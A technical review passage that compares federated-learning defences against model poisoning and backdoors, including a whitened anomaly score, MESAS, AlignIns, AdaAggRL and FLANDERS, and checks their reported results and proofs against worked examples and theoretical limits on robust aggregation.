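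Krauß and Dmitrienko's failed attack is useful evidence that MESAS resists attackers who use weighted penalties, but it does not cover other search methods. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Krauß, König and colleagues in the same group, presents one such method, AutoAdapt. It replaces the manual search for penalty weights and trains the model to stay within acceptable ranges on several measures at once.

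## Combining measures into one anomaly score

MESAS tests each measure separately and discards a model that fails on any of them. Huang and colleagues instead combine three measures into a single score per client, rank the clients by it and discard those with the highest scores.

### How the server computes the score

Each round, K clients return local models. The server then takes five steps.

1. For each client, it computes the Manhattan length of the update, the Euclidean length of the update, and the cosine similarity between the local and global models.
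2. For each measure, it adds up the absolute differences between the client's value and every other client's value. This gives each client three sums, written as a vector x.
3. It computes the covariance matrix Σ of the three sums across the clients. This matrix records how much each sum varies and how closely the sums vary together.
4. It gives each client the score

$$\delta = \sqrt{x^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,x}$$

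5. It keeps a fixed fraction p of the clients, discards the rest, which have the highest scores, and averages the remaining updates with FedAvg.

The paper contradicts itself on the last step. In its text, a high score means that a client differs little from the others, but its algorithm removes the clients with high scores. Only the algorithm makes sense, because a client whose values match everyone else's has three sums of zero and so a score of zero.

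For the second step, suppose five updates have Manhattan lengths of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20. The sums of each length's absolute differences from the others are 16, 13, 12, 13 and 34, so the longest update stands out. The contrast shrinks as the number of attackers grows. With 19 honest clients at 10 and one attacker at 20, the sum is 10 for each honest client and 190 for the attacker. With 11 honest clients and 9 attackers at the same lengths, the sum is 90 for each honest client and 110 for each attacker, and ordinary variation among honest clients could easily hide the difference.

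The final average weights each remaining client by the size of its dataset, so an attacker that gets past the filter could gain influence by overstating how much data it has.

### What whitening does

The three sums have very different scales. Manhattan lengths can be in the thousands, while cosine similarities may differ only in the third decimal place. Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix removes this difference in scale, so a sum of 3,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000 counts the same as a sum of 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.001.

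It also adjusts for correlation, which is why Huang and colleagues call the step whitening. (Whitening transforms data so that all the variables have equal variance and none are correlated.) Take two measures whose sums, a and b, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The score is then

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2\rho ab}{1-\rho^2}}$$

| Client | a | b | Score if ρ = 0 | Score if ρ = 0.8 |
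| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 3.16 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 3.80 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

If the measures are uncorrelated, client A is the most suspicious because it has unusually high values on both. If they are strongly correlated, A's second high value adds little information, so its score falls. Client B then ranks first because its values don't follow the correlation. Manhattan and Euclidean lengths normally rise together, so without adjusting for correlation, the score would count an update's length almost twice.

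As a side effect, a client can lower its score by becoming more unusual on one measure. With ρ = 0.8, B's score falls from 3.80 to 3.00 when its second sum rises from 1 to 2.4.

### The argument for Manhattan distance

Huang and colleagues argue that Manhattan distance separates updates better than Euclidean distance when a model has many parameters. They start from a known problem with high-dimensional data. Under certain conditions, the relative contrast between the longest and shortest of a set of random vectors tends to zero as the number of dimensions d grows:

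$$\text{relative contrast} = \frac{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}$$

Their proof that Manhattan distance discriminates better than Euclidean distance, however, compares only the numerators. It uses an earlier result that the gap between the longest and shortest vectors grows in proportion to √d for Manhattan distance and stays roughly constant for Euclidean distance. But Manhattan lengths grow in proportion to d, and Euclidean lengths in proportion to √d, so the relative contrast, which is the gap divided by the length, shrinks as 1/√d in both cases.

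Suppose an update has a million parameter changes, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution:

| | Manhattan | Euclidean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 797,885 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 603 | 0.707 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 0.0756% | 0.0707% |

The absolute variation is about 850 times greater for Manhattan distance, but the relative variation is only 7% greater. The absolute gap comes mostly from Manhattan distance's larger scale, which doesn't make it more informative. Whitening divides out the scale, so the larger gap can't affect the score.

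The proof also treats the ratio of two expected values as the expected value of the ratio, which is not generally valid. The theory has little bearing on real updates, because their parameters don't change independently. For example, an update enlarged twentyfold is twenty times as long in any number of dimensions.

Manhattan distance can still be useful because it depends on how an update spreads its changes over the parameters, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps.

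### Results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. For three of the attacks, the server drew ten of 200 clients each round, and one attacker took part in every tenth round over 1,500 rounds. For the distributed trigger, four of the ten clients were malicious in each of 300 rounds. Each cell gives BA, then MA, in percent.

| Defence | Model replacement | Distributed trigger | Projected | Projected, edge-case |
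| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.80 / 86.95 | 90.44 / 79.23 | 14.44 / 87.04 | 55.10 / 87.14 |
| Krum | 6.11 / 82.17 | 6.01 / 78.18 | 66.67 / 82.32 | 59.18 / 81.23 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.67 / 86.55 | 91.39 / 79.33 | 17.78 / 86.52 | 60.20 / 87.40 |
| FoolsGold | 6.67 / 85.71 | 3.43 / 77.56 | 14.44 / 84.92 | 45.41 / 85.72 |
| FLAME | 0.56 / 80.58 | 37.24 / 76.78 | 0.56 / 81.24 | 5.12 / 81.41 |
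| Whitened score | 0.56 / 86.34 | 9.98 / 79.61 | 0.56 / 86.44 | 3.06 / 86.86 |

Only the whitened score kept BA below 10% against all four attacks, and it lost almost no MA. Against the distributed trigger, FoolsGold and Krum did better than the whitened score but lost between one and two points of MA.

Its lead over FLAME on the edge-case backdoor is small. The edge-case figures are consistent with a test set of 196 images, so 3.06% would be six images and 5.12% about ten. The difference in MA is clearer, with FLAME more than five points lower.

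The method also cut BA from 61.36% to zero on a loan dataset and from 89.17% to 5.83% on a set of tweets, while lowering MA by less than a percentage point on each. On CINIC-10, a larger image dataset, it cut BA from 36.22% to 4.59% but lowered MA by nearly four points. Like every other defence in the study, it failed when half of all clients were malicious.

### Which parts of the score matter

Huang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with some of the measures removed:

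| Measures in the score | BA, projected (%) | BA, projected edge-case (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 14.44 | 55.10 |
| Manhattan | 25.56 | 64.80 |
| Euclidean | 17.78 | 54.08 |
| Cosine | 30.00 | 66.84 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 28.63 | 67.35 |
| Cosine and Euclidean | 16.11 | 63.78 |
| Manhattan and cosine | 23.68 | 6.63 |
| All three | 0.56 | 3.06 |

Contrary to the theoretical argument, Manhattan distance alone did worse than Euclidean distance alone against both attacks, but it was useful in combination with the other measures. Against the edge-case backdoor, Manhattan distance and cosine similarity provided most of the protection, and adding Euclidean distance lowered BA by only seven images. Against the plain projected attack, all three measures were necessary, even though Euclidean distance never contributed the most to the score.

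Against the plain projected attack, every smaller combination did worse than no defence. A filter that keeps few clients can make things worse when it misses an attacker. If the server keeps three of ten updates and one of the three is malicious, that update's weight rises from a tenth to a third.

The abrupt change from worse than no defence to nearly perfect is surprising, and the study gives only one figure for each combination. Repeated runs would show how much of the change is due to chance.

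Whitening mattered as much as the choice of measures. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with max normalisation, which divides each measure by its largest value, BA rose from 3.06% to 62.24% for the edge-case backdoor and from 0.56% to 25.56% for the plain projected attack. Max normalisation puts the measures on a common scale but doesn't correct for correlation, so it would rank A above B in the earlier example. The sums of differences in the second step mattered much less. A simpler version that used each client's deviation from the mean instead had a BA of 7.14% for the edge-case backdoor.

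### Why the results differ between studies

FLAME did well in these tests but nearly doubled BA in Krauß and Dmitrienko's basic setting, probably mainly because there were more attackers. FLAME keeps the largest group of similar updates, which nine malicious clients out of twenty can form but a lone attacker among ten can't. Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since FLAME's BA rose to 37.24% when four of the ten clients were malicious.

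The tests also differed in timing. Krauß and Dmitrienko measured BA immediately after a single attack. In Huang and colleagues' main tests, nine attack-free rounds followed each attack, which gave honest training and FLAME's noise time to weaken the backdoor. Timing may also explain why FLAME failed in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, where about one in ten clients in a typical round was an attacker but attacks were much more frequent.

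The whitened score has performed less well outside its original study. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) tested it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. The table shows BA averaged over three attacks, each at PDRs of 0.3 and 0.5. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and AlignIns is the paper's own defence. The non-IID averages are recalculated from the individual results because the printed averages don't match them.

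| Data | No defence (%) | Whitened score (%) | AlignIns (%) | Perfect filter (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 61.7 | 61.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 60.2 | 73.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 97.5 | 99.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 98.9 | 99.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The whitened score was no better than no defence, and on non-IID CIFAR-10 it was considerably worse. The distributed trigger, one of the three attacks, reached a backdoor accuracy of more than 50% on IID data with a fifth of the clients malicious. Huang and colleagues had reported 9.98% with twice that share of malicious clients.

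One possible reason is that the malicious clients in Huang and colleagues' tests trained more than the honest ones, which may have made their updates easier to recognise. They ran six local iterations to the honest clients' two in the tests with distributed triggers, and five to two in the edge-case tests. Two of Xu and colleagues' attacks, including the distributed trigger, only changed the training data, so the malicious clients otherwise trained like honest ones. Xu and colleagues argue that the updates from these attacks have nearly normal lengths, because the parameters needed for the main task dominate them.

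Xu and colleagues tested a competitor to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and the original results should not be taken as typical of the competing method's performance.

### The cost of always removing clients

The whitened score ranks clients but doesn't test whether anyone is attacking. The server therefore discards the same share of updates in every round, even if every client is honest.

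Huang and colleagues found that keeping 30% of the clients worked best against the edge-case backdoor, although BA stayed low for any share between 10% and 70%. With ten clients per round, keeping 30% means the server discards seven updates each round, or 10,500 over 1,500 rounds. If one attacker took part in every tenth round, only 150 updates would be malicious, so at least 98.6% of the discarded updates would be honest.

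Averaging three updates instead of ten also makes the result noisier, with about 1.8 times the random error if honest updates vary independently. The server removes the clients that differ most from the rest, so the lost updates are not a random sample.

Xu and colleagues measured MA with no attack:

| Data | Plain FedAvg (%) | Whitened score (%) | AlignIns (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 89.47 | 89.15 | 88.64 |
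| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 85.05 | 82.02 | 83.77 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 64.29 | 63.26 | 63.45 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 63.33 | 60.22 | 59.18 |

The whitened score lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1 point on IID data and by about 3 points on non-IID data. That may be acceptable for a federation that expects frequent attacks, but one that is rarely attacked would still bear the loss permanently. A server could keep more clients, but it would then inevitably include malicious ones whenever there were more attackers than clients it excluded. If nine of twenty clients are attackers, the server can keep at most 11 clients (55%) and still exclude every attacker.

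MESAS avoids this fixed cost in principle, because it removes nobody if none of its tests is significant.

### One joint score or several separate tests

A joint score can find unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose honest clients' Manhattan and Euclidean lengths have a correlation of 0.8, and a malicious client is 1.5 standard deviations above the average on one and 1.5 below it on the other. The three-sigma rule would accept both values. A joint score that measures whitened distance from the average would be 4.7 for this client, compared with 1.6 for a client 1.5 standard deviations above the average on both.

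Huang and colleagues' version loses part of this advantage. It adds up absolute differences, so values far above and far below the others both produce large sums. The two clients in the example would therefore have similar sums and similar scores. The method can still find a client that is unusual on one measure and ordinary on another, like client B in the earlier table.

Separate tests are better than a joint score at finding a single extreme value among many measures. With six uncorrelated measures, a malicious client that is 3.5 standard deviations from the average on one and 0.5 on the other five has a joint score of 3.7. An honest client that is 1.6 standard deviations from the average on all six has a joint score of 3.9, so the server would discard it first. The three-sigma rule, applied to each measure separately, would flag only the malicious client.

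The number of clients also limits how many measures a joint score can combine. The server can invert the covariance matrix only if there are more clients than measures, so three measures need at least four clients. With twenty clients, the 378 values that MESAS computes for ResNet-18 can vary in at most 19 independent directions, so the matrix has no inverse. A joint score would then need a simplified covariance matrix or far fewer measures. Separate tests have no such limit, but each additional test is another chance to discard an honest client.

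### AlignIns: overall direction and individual signs

AlignIns uses two tests, and an update must pass both. The first takes the cosine between the client's update and the global model. The COS measure in MESAS instead compares the entire local model with the global one, so it changes when an attacker rescales the update.

The second test compares the signs of a client's changes with those of the majority. For each parameter, the server checks whether most clients raised or lowered it. It then takes the 30% of parameters that the client changed most and calculates the share that moved in the majority's direction. Suppose the majority signs for four parameters are (+, −, +, +) and a client's update is (0.9, 0.5, 0.02, 0.01). Three of the four signs match, so agreement is 75%. If the server checks only the two largest changes, agreement drops to 50%, because the tiny changes no longer offset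 the disagreement on an important parameter.

For each measure, the server subtracts the median of all the clients' values and divides by their standard deviation. It discards an update if either result is above 1 or below -1, so an update can also be discarded for unusually high agreement. The server then shortens any remaining update that exceeds the median length and averages all the remaining updates.

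A limit of one standard deviation is strict. If honest values were normally distributed and the two measures were independent, about 53% of honest clients would fail at least one test in a round without an attack. AlignIns doesn't set in advance how many clients it removes, but as shown above, it loses a similar amount of MA to the whitened score when there is no attack.

In Xu and colleagues' backdoor tests, AlignIns came close to a perfect filter. An ablation on CIFAR-10 at a PDR of 0.5, with an attack that only adds a pixel trigger to the training data, shows what each part contributed:

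| Parts in use | BA, IID (%) | BA, non-IID (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign test only | 2.88 | 94.07 |
| Cosine test only | 3.82 | 77.58 |
| Both tests | 2.04 | 47.04 |
| Both tests and clipping | 2.44 | 1.70 |

Xu and colleagues present AlignIns as a defence based on the direction of updates. With IID data, either of its tests was enough on its own. With non-IID data, the defence also depended on limiting the length of updates. Combining the tests helped, but backdoor accuracy was still 47.04% until clipping reduced it to 1.70%.

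The choice of limits also matters. On non-IID CIFAR-10, raising both limits from 1 to 2 increased BA from 1.70% to 57.47% for the same attack. Against a projected attack, tightening only the cosine limit from 1 to 0.5 raised BA from 2.31% to 63.60%, even though a stricter filter should admit fewer attackers. Tightening both limits gave a BA of 3.29%. On CIFAR-100, BA stayed below 1% for every combination tested.

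Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far AlignIns's output can be from the average of the honest updates. The proof assumes that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, which means at most six of twenty. Their experiments include at most 30% malicious clients, so neither the proof nor the experiments cover Krauß and Dmitrienko's setting with nine attackers.

### Using earlier rounds

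The defences so far judge a client from one round, but its behaviour over time can also help. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea against untargeted attacks. Honest clients train on much the same data each time, so their updates should reflect similar data from round to round. In the paper's tests on MNIST with four attacks, honest clients were consistently stable in this respect, while malicious ones followed no clear pattern.

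Their defence, AdaAggRL, estimates each client's data by gradient inversion. The server starts with 16 random images and adjusts them for 30 steps, so that training on them would change the model in roughly the same direction as the client's update. It then uses an image-recognition network to turn the images into lists of features, and computes four similarities:

- between the client's update and the one the reconstructed images would produce, which indicates how reliable the reconstruction is;
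- between the client's current and earlier data;
- between its current data and the average across clients;
- between its earlier data and that average.

The last three range from 1 for identical data down to about 0.08.

AdaAggRL learns to weight these similarities through reinforcement learning, which adjusts decisions by trial and error to increase a reward. The reward is the fall in the global model's loss after each round. The learned policy chooses a threshold and four weights that add up to 1, and can change them every round.

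Suppose the server chooses weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6. An honest client with similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 scores 0.82. A malicious client with similarities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.40. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the server discards any client that scores no more than 0.6 times the highest score. If the highest score is 0.82, the cut-off is 0.49 and the server discards the malicious client.

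The server also keeps a count of suspicious rounds for each client. The count rises by one each round the client falls below the cut-off and otherwise drops by one, with a minimum of zero. The server divides the client's weight by a penalty factor raised to the power of this count. With a factor of 2, a client with a count of 3 has an eighth of its normal weight, so it can't regain full influence by behaving well for one round.

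Whitening also changes its weights each round, but it derives them only from how the clients' values vary, whereas AdaAggRL can learn which signals help the model improve. However, AdaAggRL needs a simulated federation to learn in, and its policy may work poorly if real attacks differ from the simulated ones. Wang and colleagues report more stable accuracy than existing defences on four datasets, including against an attack that itself uses reinforcement learning.

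Gradient inversion also raises a privacy problem, because it is designed to reconstruct the data that federated learning is supposed to keep on the client. Huang and colleagues reject FedInv, an earlier defence, for this reason.

FLANDERS uses history more directly, by forecasting the clients' models. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) arranges the local models in a matrix Θ, with one row for each parameter and one column for each client, and predicts it from the previous round:

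$$\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B + E_t$$

The matrix A describes how parameters influence one another, B describes how clients influence one another, and E is random noise. The server estimates A and B from earlier rounds, and a large gap between a client's model and the forecast for it suggests an anomaly. With one parameter and one client, A and B are single numbers. If their product is 0.9 and the last value was 2.0, the forecast is 1.8, and a returned value of 3.0 differs from it by 1.2. For the eleven million parameters of ResNet-18, A would have about 121 trillion entries, so a server could apply the method only to a small selection or a compressed version of the parameters.

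Both methods need clients that return often and that the server can recognise. A federation of twenty hospitals can meet this condition, but a keyboard app may not. In the Gboard run that Daly and colleagues describe, each device took part only 2.3 times on average, which leaves the server almost no history to compare.

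## Telling unusual data from poisoned data

A filter removes updates that differ from the rest, but honest updates also differ when clients hold different data. An update from a client with rare data can look as abnormal as one containing a backdoor, and discarding that update may lose information that no other client has.

### Two kinds of non-IID data

Krauß and Dmitrienko distinguish data that are unbalanced within each client from data that also differ between clients. Suppose three clients each hold 100 images of cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The table gives the number of each, in that order.

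| Client | IID | Unbalanced within clients | Different between clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 60, 40, 0, 0 |
| B | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 30, 50, 20 |
| C | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 5, 95 |

If every client has mostly cats, honest updates should still resemble one another. In the last column, client A has no ships or trucks and client C has no cats or dogs, so their models learn quite different things.

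To unbalance each client's data, Krauß and Dmitrienko gave every client 1,408 images of a main class and 128 of each of the other nine. They describe the clients' data as similarly distributed, but the main class probably varied from client to client, because the honest local models had an average MA of 47.15%, while averaging their updates gave 65.92%. If every model had been biased towards the same class, averaging would have kept the bias.

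A coin flip for each client and class decided whether the client held that class at all, and the proportions were then set at random, so that the data differed between clients. One client got 2,461 images of one class, 99 of another and none of the other eight. Two of the ten classes each appeared at only seven of the twenty clients.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) sorted MNIST by digit, divided it among the clients in that order, and tested Krum, the median and other rules on it. Krauß and Dmitrienko's claim that nobody had tested defences on data of this kind before is therefore too strong, at least for untargeted attacks.

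### Why an honest client can look like an attacker

Take an untrained model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every image. Its last layer has a bias for each class, a constant that it adds to the class's score. In the first training step, each bias changes by

$$\eta \cdot (\text{share of training images with that label} - 0.1)$$

where η is the learning rate. An honest client has no trucks and twice the usual share of cars. An attacker has 10% of each but labels its trucks as cars. In both cases, 20% of the labels are "car" and none are "truck". With a learning rate of 0.01, the car bias rises by 0.001 and the truck bias falls by 0.001 for both clients.

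Other parameters may still differ because the images do, and the biases also start to differ as the model improves. A trained model seldom mistakes the honest client's images for trucks, so training on them has little to correct. The model correctly predicts "truck" for the attacker's images, so training on them has to suppress that answer. This fits Krauß and Dmitrienko's remark that MESAS detects attacks more accurately in later rounds.

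An honest client with only a few classes can stand out on all six MESAS measures. Its updates may be longer, which raises EUCL, MIN, MAX and usually COS. They also point in a different direction, which affects COUNT. Large shifts in the last layer can change VAR.

*Coward* (2025) found that an attacker can look more normal than honest clients. In a highly non-IID federation, one client planted a pixel backdoor, and its updates were slightly shorter than most honest ones. Some honest clients had large datasets heavily skewed towards certain classes. A filter that removed the longest updates would have discarded honest clients first.

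### MESAS on data unbalanced within clients

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested the pixel backdoor for one round, again with nine of the twenty clients malicious. Averaging only the honest updates gave a backdoor accuracy of 1.40% and a main-task accuracy of 65.92%.

| Attack | No defence | FoolsGold | MESAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDR 0.1 | 43.96 / 65.48 | 3.45 / 50.13 | 2.13 / 64.70 |
| PDR 0.1, rescaled | 45.94 / 65.31 | 3.45 / 50.13 | 2.24 / 64.69 |
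| PDR 0.3 | 57.68 / 65.64 | 39.05 / 57.60 | 1.46 / 65.49 |
| PDR 0.3, rescaled | 63.66 / 64.02 | 47.00 / 56.80 | 1.40 / 65.92 |
| PDR 0.1, benign angle | 23.35 / 66.70 | 1.58 / 65.79 | 1.45 / 66.47 |
| PDR 0.1, benign angle, rescaled | 55.28 / 60.38 | 1.75 / 64.86 | 1.45 / 66.47 |

MESAS came close to a perfect filter in all six tests. FoolsGold, which matched it on IID data, lost 13 points of MA in the first two tests compared with the model before the round, and let much of the backdoor through at a PDR of 0.3. It did well only in the two tests where the attackers had adapted their angle. Simple clustering also did well in the tests with adapted angles, with BAs of 1.40% and 1.44%, presumably because the attackers had all moved to the same angle and so formed a clear group.

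Krauß and Dmitrienko report that MESAS discarded one or two honest clients in these tests. They say it discarded two under the rescaled attack at a PDR of 0.3, but this is hard to reconcile with results identical to the average of all eleven honest updates.

### MESAS on data that differ between clients

The main result comes from a model that had trained for 50 benign rounds on the random class mixtures. Without a defence, the attack reached a BA of 77.37%. MESAS reduced it to 2.37%, while the other defences left it between 52.75% (median aggregation) and 89.55% (Multi-Krum).

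MESAS even reached a higher MA here than a perfect filter, which would average only the honest updates. MESAS had an MA of 37.52%, while the perfect filter had an MA of 32.45% and a BA of 12.71%. Removing attackers alone can't explain this difference. MESAS probably also discarded some honest clients whose models assigned too many images to the attacker's target class, but Krauß and Dmitrienko don't report how many honest clients it dropped.

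The appendix has four more tests. Two use a model from round one, and two use a federation of 100 clients from which the server draws 20 each round. Each cell again gives BA, then MA, in percent.

| Test | Before the round | Honest updates only | No defence | FLTrust | MESAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 50 | 5.18 / 36.51 | 12.71 / 32.45 | 77.37 / 38.72 | 81.61 / 26.81 | 2.37 / 37.52 |
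| Round one | 8.17 / 59.52 | 37.97 / 36.09 | 80.85 / 32.57 | 23.02 / 57.27 | 41.64 / 35.08 |
| Round one, rescaled | 8.17 / 59.52 | 37.97 / 36.09 | 85.41 / 30.19 | 23.05 / 57.02 | 15.58 / 47.29 |
| 100 clients | 9.54 / 59.26 | 15.14 / 40.47 | 70.58 / 46.00 | 24.26 / 47.00 | 2.00 / 40.95 |
| 100 clients, rescaled | 9.54 / 59.26 | 15.14 / 40.47 | 87.10 / 35.14 | 25.30 / 49.16 | 0.08 / 46.70 |

Krauß and Dmitrienko's claim that MESAS outperforms the other defences in round one holds for the rescaled attack but not for the plain one. Against the plain attack, FLTrust had a much lower BA than MESAS and an MA 22 points higher.

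However, FLTrust did well mainly by changing the model very little. A server that skipped the round would have done even better, with a BA of 8.17% and an MA of 59.52%. MESAS ended up close to the average of the honest updates, so it may have removed most or all of the attackers. In that case, most of its BA of 41.64% would have come from honest clients whose models favoured the target class, not from the backdoor.

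With 100 clients, MESAS had by far the lowest BA in both tests. Its MA was 6 points lower than FLTrust's against the plain attack and 2.5 points lower against the rescaled one.

In all of these settings, honest training damaged the model. Averaging only the honest updates lowered MA by 4 points in round 50, by 23 in round one and by 19 with 100 clients. Each client trained for ten passes over a dataset that might contain only two or three classes, so its model probably forgot the others. An operator would want to fix this, for example with shorter local training, before addressing attackers. The tests therefore show how well the defences separate clients in a federation that is working badly.

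The starting models are also odd, since the round-one model had an MA of 59.52% and the round-50 model only 36.51%. Krauß and Dmitrienko may have swapped the two, because their 100-client model, also from round 50, had an MA of 59.26%. If so, the headline result comes from round one, and MESAS did much worse against the plain attack in round 50.

### Significance levels and false alarms

MESAS decides whether a difference is suspicious by comparing a test's p-value with a significance level. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if both sides of the median follow the same distribution. Krauß and Dmitrienko used three levels:

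- 0.0001 for IID data
- 0.001 for data unbalanced within clients
- 0.03 for data that differ between clients

A higher level makes the tests more sensitive. This is useful when honest clients vary more, because poisoned models then stand out less and a less sensitive test would miss them.

The choice of significance level can decide whether an attack succeeds. In the earlier example, eleven honest clients have values from 95 to 105 and nine malicious ones have values from 116 to 124. The t-test, with a statistic of 4.6, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test both give p-values of about 0.0002. MESAS would remove the malicious clients at either of the non-IID levels, but at the IID level it would keep them unless another measure exposed them.

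The server's operator therefore has to know what kind of data the clients hold, although federated learning is meant to keep those data hidden. Krauß and Dmitrienko call the choice of level the major limitation of MESAS. In their experiments, the right level seemed to depend only on the data setting, but they accept that new tasks may need different levels and leave an automatic way to choose them to future work. This weakens their claim that MESAS adapts to its application without hard thresholds.

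The whitened score has no significance level to set, but the server still has to choose what share of clients to keep. Huang and colleagues argue that the score adapts to non-IID data because its weights change, but Xu and colleagues' results on non-IID CIFAR-10 did not support this claim.

MESAS runs so many tests that false alarms are likely at the highest significance level. The following estimate is calculated, not measured. If each parameter array counts as a layer, MESAS computes 378 values per client for ResNet-18. Applying three tests to each value gives 1,134 tests in the first pass, excluding the three-sigma rule. If there are no real differences to detect and the server doesn't correct for the number of tests, the expected number of false alarms is 1,134 times the significance level.

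| Data | Significance level | Expected false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IID | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Unbalanced within clients | 0.001 | 1.1 |
| Different between clients | 0.03 | 34 |

The number of false alarms depends on what counts as a layer. If MESAS tested only the 21 convolutional and fully connected layers and the whole model, there would be 396 tests and an average of about 12 false alarms at a significance level of 0.03. These averages hold even if the tests aren't independent, but false alarms from related measures will tend to occur in the same rounds. Real non-IID data could produce more alarms, because a few honest clients with long updates make the values lopsided even without an attack.

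Each alarm can remove more than one honest client, since MESAS drops the entire smaller cluster and then starts another pass. At a significance level of 0.03, almost every first pass would remove clients. The loop would end mainly because the tests lose power as the number of clients falls. With three values on each side, for example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

MESAS discarded one or two honest clients in the within-client tests, which roughly matches the estimate. Krauß and Dmitrienko also say that MESAS does not harm training when nobody attacks. But their run of 100 rounds used IID data, for which false alarms should be rare. A long run without attackers on data that differ between clients would test this claim much better.

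### A limit on every aggregation rule

Better statistics can't remove the problem completely. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the data of eleven of twenty clients favour the value 0 while the data of the other nine favour 1. The server knows that up to nine clients are malicious.

If the nine clients at 1 are malicious, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and nine of the eleven clients at 0 are malicious, the honest clients are nine at 1 and two at 0, so the right answer is 9/11, or 0.82. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Its safest choice is the midpoint, 0.41, which is wrong by 0.41 either way. If only two clients were at 1 and at most two were malicious, the right answer would be between 0 and 0.11, and the midpoint would be wrong by at most 0.06.

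Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a general version of this result. Of n clients, f are malicious, where f is less than half of n. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The average loss of the honest clients is smooth and strongly convex. It has a single lowest point and curves upwards by at least μ everywhere.
- Honest clients' gradients, which show how the loss changes with each parameter, don't differ too much. Their average squared distance from the mean honest gradient is at most ζ² + B² times the squared length of that mean.

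The constant ζ describes disagreement that can remain even at the best model, and B describes disagreement that grows as the model moves away from it. An algorithm can then guarantee a loss within ε of the best possible only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \geq \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot\zeta^2$$

With B = 0 and the same ζ, the minimum error with nine attackers among twenty clients is 36 times that with two. With B = 1, a guarantee is possible only if attackers make up less than a third of the clients, or at most six of twenty. If B² is 2/9 or more, no algorithm can offer any guarantee against nine attackers in twenty. An honest majority is therefore not always enough when clients' data differ.

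This is a worst-case result about the overall loss, not backdoors, and it assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have. MESAS can therefore succeed against nine attackers in particular experiments without contradicting the theorem, but those experiments don't guarantee that it will succeed in general.

Later papers prove similar limits. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two learning problems that have different best models but for which a robust rule returns the same result. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs a rule that meets the formal definition of robustness but makes training minimise the wrong function.

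Karimireddy and colleagues showed how training can avoid the minimum error. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data, all the honest gradients are zero at the best model, so ζ can be zero. They prove that training can then reach the best model despite the attackers, if B² is small enough for the share of attackers. They consider this assumption realistic for large networks. The result is less reassuring for backdoors, because a network that can fit every honest client's data can probably fit the trigger as well.

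### Which honest clients are excluded

Robust rules can ignore minority data even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit was rarer than the one before, with twenty clients, all of them honest. The last column shows the effect of their remedy, bucketing, in which the server averages random pairs of updates before applying the rule. All figures are MA in percent.

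| Rule | IID | Non-IID | Non-IID with bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 98.74 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 93.27 |
| Median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 95.59 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 97.34 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 98.75 |

An accuracy below 90% in this test means the model learned only the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the average without excluding any participant, lost no accuracy.

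Bucketing helps because the averaged updates of client pairs resemble one another more than individual clients' updates do. But one malicious client corrupts its pair's average, so nine attackers among twenty clients could corrupt nine of the ten averages.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by copying an honest client's update. When five of 25 clients did this on non-IID data, MA fell to 37.33% with Krum and 64.27% with the median, compared with 92.73% for a plain average. Examining each update on its own can't reveal the attack, because each copy is an honest update. The server could look for duplicates, but the attacker could make them harder to find by adding a little noise.

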